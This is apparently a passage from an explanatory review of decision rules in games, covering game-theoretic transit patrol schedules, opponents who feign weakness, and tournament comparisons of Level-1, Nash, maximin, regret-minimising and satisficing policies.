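Without delays, the fixed schedules allowed an evasion rate of 11.2%, so even a 5% chance of interruption was enough to make them ineffective. Expected-utility maximisation requires the new policy when the agent's executed action may differ from its intended one, because the fixed schedules are optimal only if officers are never late.

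The researchers then ran a field test on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays. Officers used the game-theoretic policy on 11 days and random schedules on the other 10, without being told which they had. The policy led to 15.5 warnings, citations and arrests per half hour, compared with 9.6 for the random schedules. Under both systems, officers could get new instructions if they were delayed. They also asked eight times to change a location they thought unpromising, always when using the random schedules.

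Most of the improvement came from sending officers where there were more passengers. They checked 97 people per half hour under the policy and 61 under the random schedules, but caught about 16% of those checked in both cases. The Sheriff's Department had advised against testing fixed schedules any further, so the field test doesn't measure the benefit of planning for interruptions. It was also too short for regular passengers to learn the patrol pattern and adapt to it.

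### Opponents who hide their skill

An opponent can also fake a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can favour rock without lowering its average score against an agent that plays all three moves equally. Once the agent responds by always playing paper, the opponent can switch to scissors and win every round until the agent notices. An agent that limits its worst-case loss to 1/3 can still be fooled, but it loses only a third as much per round. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) describes existing methods as vulnerable to deceptive opponents like this.

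Execution noise also lets a skilled player deceive opponents by missing on purpose to seem clumsy. If Aspinall had convinced Anderson that he rarely finishes from 50, Anderson might have aimed at the single 10 when he should have aimed at the bullseye. Unlike faking a preference for rock, missing on purpose usually loses points. A player who gives up 2 points per round for three rounds to hide their skill, and then gains an extra 1 point per round, comes out ahead only if more than six rounds remain after those three.

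Archibald and Shoham, in *Hustling in Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Execution* (2011), study repeated games in which one player's true skill isn't common knowledge. They provide a "hustle-proof" strategy that maximises a player's payoff whatever the other player's true skill. This is more ambitious than guaranteeing a minimum payoff, since an agent that always prepared for the most skilful possible opponent could win too little against a weak one. The guarantee also doesn't depend on judging the opponent's skill correctly from its past throws, which is an advantage against a hustler, whose throws are a poor guide to its skill.

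## How do simple rules compare when the other player's type is unknown?

An agent that meets a stranger only once can't study its opponent over many rounds, as a darts or poker player can, and it may not know all the payoffs. Researchers have compared decision rules for this situation by testing them on thousands of different games, each played once.

### Ten ways to play one game

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, compared ten policies. Their paper includes this example, with the agent's payoff first in each pair:

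| | Other plays left | Other plays centre | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 58, 57 | 32, 89 | 94, 41 |
| Agent plays middle | 34, 46 | 23, 31 | 37, 16 |
| Agent plays down | 70, 74 | 41, 12 | 23, 53 |

The policies would choose as follows:

| Policy | What it looks for | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Any action |
| Maxmax | The agent's highest possible payoff | Up (94) |
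| Maximin | The highest worst payoff | Up (32) |
| Level-1 | The highest average payoff if the other player picks at random | Up (61.3) |
| Dominance-1 | The same, after ruling out the other player's dominated actions | Down (55.5) |
| Level-2 | The best reply to Level-1 | Down (70) |
| Level-3 | The best reply to Level-2 | Down (41) |
| Nash | A Nash equilibrium without randomisation | Down (70) |
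| Social maximum | The highest total for both players | Down (144) |
| Equality | The smallest difference between the players' payoffs | Up (1) |

A dominated action is worse than some other action whatever happens. Right is dominated here because the other player always gets more from left.

If an agent's utilities are its payoffs, Level-1 maximises expected utility under the crude belief that the other player is equally likely to choose each action. Dominance-1, Level-2 and Level-3 also maximise expected utility, but with different beliefs.

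None of the ten policies sets an aspiration level. A satisficer that wanted at least 50 and gave left, centre and right equal probabilities would choose up, which succeeds two times in three. If it wanted only 40, it would be indifferent between up and down.

### How Level-1 did in the tournament

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions from 2 to 20 and hid up to 80% of the payoffs, which the policies estimated from the visible ones. They also varied how far the players' interests agreed by setting the correlation between the two players' payoffs to 0.5, 0 or −0.5. For each combination, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig generated 25,000 random games and had every policy play every other policy and itself.

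They scored the policies in three ways. The first score is the average payoff against all ten policies, with Level-1 and Dominance-1 given half weight because they so often choose the same action. The second is the average payoff against whichever policy is worst for the agent. The third is the policy's average rank across all possible mixtures of opponents, where 100 means that it always came first and 0 that it always came last. The table shows the results for seven policies, averaged over game sizes and amounts of missing information:

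| Policy | Average payoff: aligned | Average payoff: unrelated | Average payoff: opposed | Worst opponent: aligned | Worst opponent: unrelated | Worst opponent: opposed | Rank score, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 40.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 | −21.6 | 81 |
| Level-1 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 | −23.5 | 76 |
| Level-2 | 38.5 | 23.3 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | −39.1 | 65 |
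| Social maximum | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 7.1 | −9.8 | 59 |
| Nash | 43.1 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 6.0 | −8.7 | 54 |
| Maximin | 23.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 45 |
| Random | 7.3 | 0.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −15.3 | 6 |

Level-1 did almost as well as Dominance-1 without using the other player's payoffs. Ignoring those payoffs protects it from errors in estimating them, and averaging over its own payoffs reduces the effect of errors in those. The Nash policy is more sensitive to errors because a single wrong payoff can change which outcomes are equilibria. When 20% of the payoffs were missing in games with opposed interests, the Nash policy matched its full-information choice less than 20% of the time.

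Level-1's weakness is that it is predictable. When interests were opposed, it scored −23.5 against its worst opponent, which was probably Level-2. Random's worst result was higher. Maximin was the safest policy in these games. People often play Level-1, which was the most common policy in six of the eleven analyses of laboratory games that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig collected. A maximiser facing a person will therefore often do better with Level-2.

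The Nash policy's poor results are partly due to the study's design. The researchers excluded randomised equilibria as too hard to compute, so the policy chose at random when a game had no other equilibrium. This happened in 93% of games with 20 actions, opposed interests and no missing payoffs. In games where the policy could find an equilibrium, its average payoff was within 5% of the best, but simpler policies always matched it. The Nash policy still did badly against its worst opponent in these games.

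These results don't count against expected-utility maximisation. A Nash player expects the other player to choose an equilibrium action, and most of the policies in the tournament often chose something else. A maximiser that knew the mix of policies would earn at least as much on average as any of the ten.

### Choosing between several forecasts

A level-1 player assigns equal probabilities because it has no information about the other player. An agent might instead have several forecasts that disagree. A maximiser can average them, while a maximin agent judges each action by the forecast that gives it the lowest expected utility.

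Another option is to minimise regret, which is the difference between the payoff an agent gets and the best it could have got against what the other player did. The rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, use a game that shows how it differs from maximin:

| Agent's payoff | Other plays safe | Other plays risky |
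|---|---|---|
| Agent plays safe | 1 | 1 |
| Agent plays risky | 0 | 3 |

A maximin player chooses the safe action, which guarantees 1. A player who minimises maximum regret chooses the risky action, because its maximum regret is 1 and the safe action's is 2. An expected-utility maximiser who considers the other player's actions equally likely also chooses the risky action, because its expected payoff is then 1.5. Two maximin players get 1 each, and two players using either of the other rules get 3 each.

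Galeazzi and Galeazzi compared four rules: maximising expected utility, maximin and two versions of regret minimisation. They used random symmetric games with 2 to 15 actions. In each game, both players had the same two, three or seven randomly generated forecasts. They ran ten simulations of 10,000 games for each setting.

With seven forecasts and at least five actions, the maximiser earned more than the other rules in every simulation, whichever rule it faced. In two-action games, one version of regret minimisation came first in 57 of 60 simulations, though its lead was rarely statistically significant. Maximin usually came last. The margins were often small. In one simulation with payoffs from 0 to 50 and a regret minimiser as the opponent, the maximiser averaged 32.36, another regret minimiser 32.23 and maximin 31.79.

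The program generated the forecasts at random, which probably explains much of this pattern. No forecast reliably predicted the other player's choice, and the average of several forecasts tends to be closer to equal probabilities than a single forecast is. The maximiser therefore came to resemble Level-1 as the number of forecasts grew. Maximin did the opposite because it relied on the most pessimistic forecast for each action.

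The same explanation fits the success of regret minimisation in two-action games. Suppose that the forecasts of the chance that the other player chooses left have a midpoint of c and extend a distance h on either side. The successful version of regret minimisation then chooses like a maximiser who puts that chance at

(c + h) / (1 + 2h).

With forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.25, while a maximiser who averages them uses 0.2. The formula's result is never further from one half than the midpoint is, so the regret minimiser trusts the random forecasts less.

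Galeazzi and Galeazzi also tested the rules in decisions without another player. When the true probabilities lay within the range of the forecasts, the maximiser did best in almost every setting. When they lay outside it, the results were similar to those from the games. The advantage of regret minimisation therefore seems to depend on bad forecasts.

The games may have been unfavourable to maximin. Both players received the same payoff when they chose the same action, and unrelated payoffs otherwise. The simulations therefore didn't include the mostly competitive games where maximin was the safest policy in Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's tournament.

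### When does regret minimisation win?

The earlier paper *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) reports a stronger result for regret. It used random symmetric games with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 10. Some players assigned equal probabilities to the other player's actions. The rest assigned no probabilities and applied maximin to their payoffs, to their regrets, or to payoffs adjusted for altruism or rivalry.

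Among players who did not use probabilities, regret minimisers averaged 6.63 against each other and 6.65 against players who applied maximin to their payoffs. The maximin players averaged 6.46 against regret minimisers and 6.47 against each other. Galeazzi and Franke proved that regret minimisation is the only evolutionarily stable rule of these four, so a few players using one of the other three can't spread through a population of regret minimisers.

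When each player has two actions, a regret minimiser without probabilities makes the same choices as Level-1. Suppose up gives a payoff a higher than down if the other player chooses left, and down gives a payoff b higher than up if the other player chooses right. The largest regret is b for up and a for down, so the regret minimiser chooses up if a is greater than b. Up then also has the higher average payoff, so Level-1 chooses it too. If one action is better in both cases, both rules choose it.

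In the simulations that included all the players, populations with rare random changes of type ended up with about 28% regret minimisers without probabilities, 38% regret minimisers with equal probabilities and 28% ordinary maximisers with equal probabilities. All three choose the same actions, so the small differences between their simulated payoffs are due to chance.

It still holds that an agent unable to form probabilities does better in these games by minimising regret than by using maximin. In games with more actions, regret minimisation and Level-1 can lead to different choices, and in the later simulations it is mostly better to average the forecasts and then maximise expected utility.

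### Two maximin players who beat two Nash players

Maximin can still beat equilibrium play in games where both players can gain. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, analyse a symmetric game with these payoffs for the agent:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 4 | 8 | 7 |
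| Agent plays C | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Every action then earns 5.75 on average, so neither player can gain by switching. The maximin strategy is to choose B with probability 5/8 and C with probability 3/8. It averages 5.5 if the other player chooses A or C and 6.5 if the other player chooses B, so it guarantees an average of at least 5.5.

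When two maximin players meet, neither plays A, so each averages 5/8 × 6.5 + 3/8 × 5.5 = 6.125. Adding Level-1, which always plays B, gives this comparison:

| Agent's strategy | Against Nash | Against maximin | Against Level-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.75 | 5.625 | 7.5 |
| Maximin | 5.75 | 6.125 | 6.5 |
| Level-1 | 5.75 | 7.625 | 8 |

Maximin therefore has an advantage over Nash, but not over maximising in general. A Level-1 player, who maximises on the expectation that the other player chooses at random, does at least as well as both in every column. A Level-2 player can still exploit this by choosing A, which gets 9 and leaves the Level-1 player with 4. A satisficer that insists on at least 4 in every case also chooses B, so two such satisficers would get 8 each. A satisficer that considers the three replies equally likely and wants 9 would choose A, and two of those would get 7 each.

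Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games where two maximin players both earn more than in any Nash equilibrium exist whenever each player has at least two actions and at least one player has three or more. In all but a negligible set of these games, maximin players keep this advantage under sufficiently small changes to the payoffs. The advantage can't occur when both players have only two actions, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

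The theorems don't show that maximin is better on average. The opposite ranking is just as robust and can occur when each player has two actions. In a count of symmetric three-action games where players only rank the outcomes, a third had exactly one equilibrium without randomisation. Among those, maximin gave the same result as Nash in 72.7%, a better result for both players in 3.9% and a worse result for both in 23.4%.

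The ranking can reverse without any change in the players' incentives. In a variation on the game above, two maximin players get 6 each and two Nash players average 5.25. Now add 1 to a player's payoff whenever the other player chooses B, and subtract 1 whenever the other player chooses C. A player can't affect its own adjustment, so its best replies stay the same. The Nash players still average 5.25, but the maximin players now get 5 each.

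An arms-race model is a more practical example. Two players start with equal resources, and each splits its own between weapons and production. They then share the total output in proportion to their weapons. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends half its resources on weapons and ends up with goods worth half its original resources. A maximin player prepares for a rival who spends everything on weapons. Such a rival leaves little output to win, so the maximin player spends only 41% of its resources on weapons. Two maximin players therefore each end up with goods worth 59% of their original resources.

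### What would slips change?

None of these studies models execution noise directly. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig note that their random opponent could represent a 10% chance that the other policies go wrong. They also expect complicated policies to have more processing errors, but a mistake in working out what to do is closer to estimate error than to execution noise.

The effect of random slips can be calculated from their results. If a random action replaces the agent's intended action 10% of the time, a policy's average payoff becomes 90% of its original value plus 10% of the Random policy's. Across all games, Level-1 falls from 27.4 to 24.8 and Nash from 21.2 to 19.2. This can't change the policies' ranking by average payoff, because the same calculation applies to all of them. Random slips by the other player help Level-1, because they make its assumption that the other player acts randomly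 more accurate.

The order also stays the same in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's game. When random actions replace 10% of both players' actions and the players don't adjust their strategies, two Level-1 players average 7.74, two maximin players 6.05 and two Nash players 5.73.

Slips can change the ranking when some actions are more error-prone than others, or when a slip leads to a neighbouring action, as in the example of the line with the loss region. A maximiser can account for these differences, but maximin ignores how likely each slip is.

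### The missing experiment

A direct test would add satisficers to Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's tournament. One could follow the target-probability rule using the same equal probabilities as Level-1, so that any difference between it and Level-1 came from the rule rather than the belief. Another could follow the threshold rule with a stated way of breaking ties.

Suppose a satisficer faces an opponent that chooses at random, all payoffs are visible and follow a bell curve, and the satisficer's target is the median payoff. It then picks the action with the most payoffs above the median. With two actions, its average gain over choosing at random is 75% of Level-1's, and the figure approaches 80% as the number of actions grows. Level-1 is bound to do better here because it correctly believes that the opponent chooses at random. That belief is wrong against opponents that choose deliberately, so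 the calculation doesn't show which rule would do better against them.

The experiment would also need several kinds of slip, including some that affect certain actions more than others, and agents that misjudge how often they slip. The researchers would have to fix each aspiration level before seeing the results, because choosing the best one afterwards would overstate how well the satisficer performs. They should report both the average payoff and how often each policy reached the target, since a maximiser aims for the first and a satisficer for the second. The strongest evidence for satisficing would be a higher average payoff than that of a maximiser with the same information, over a wide range of aspiration levels.
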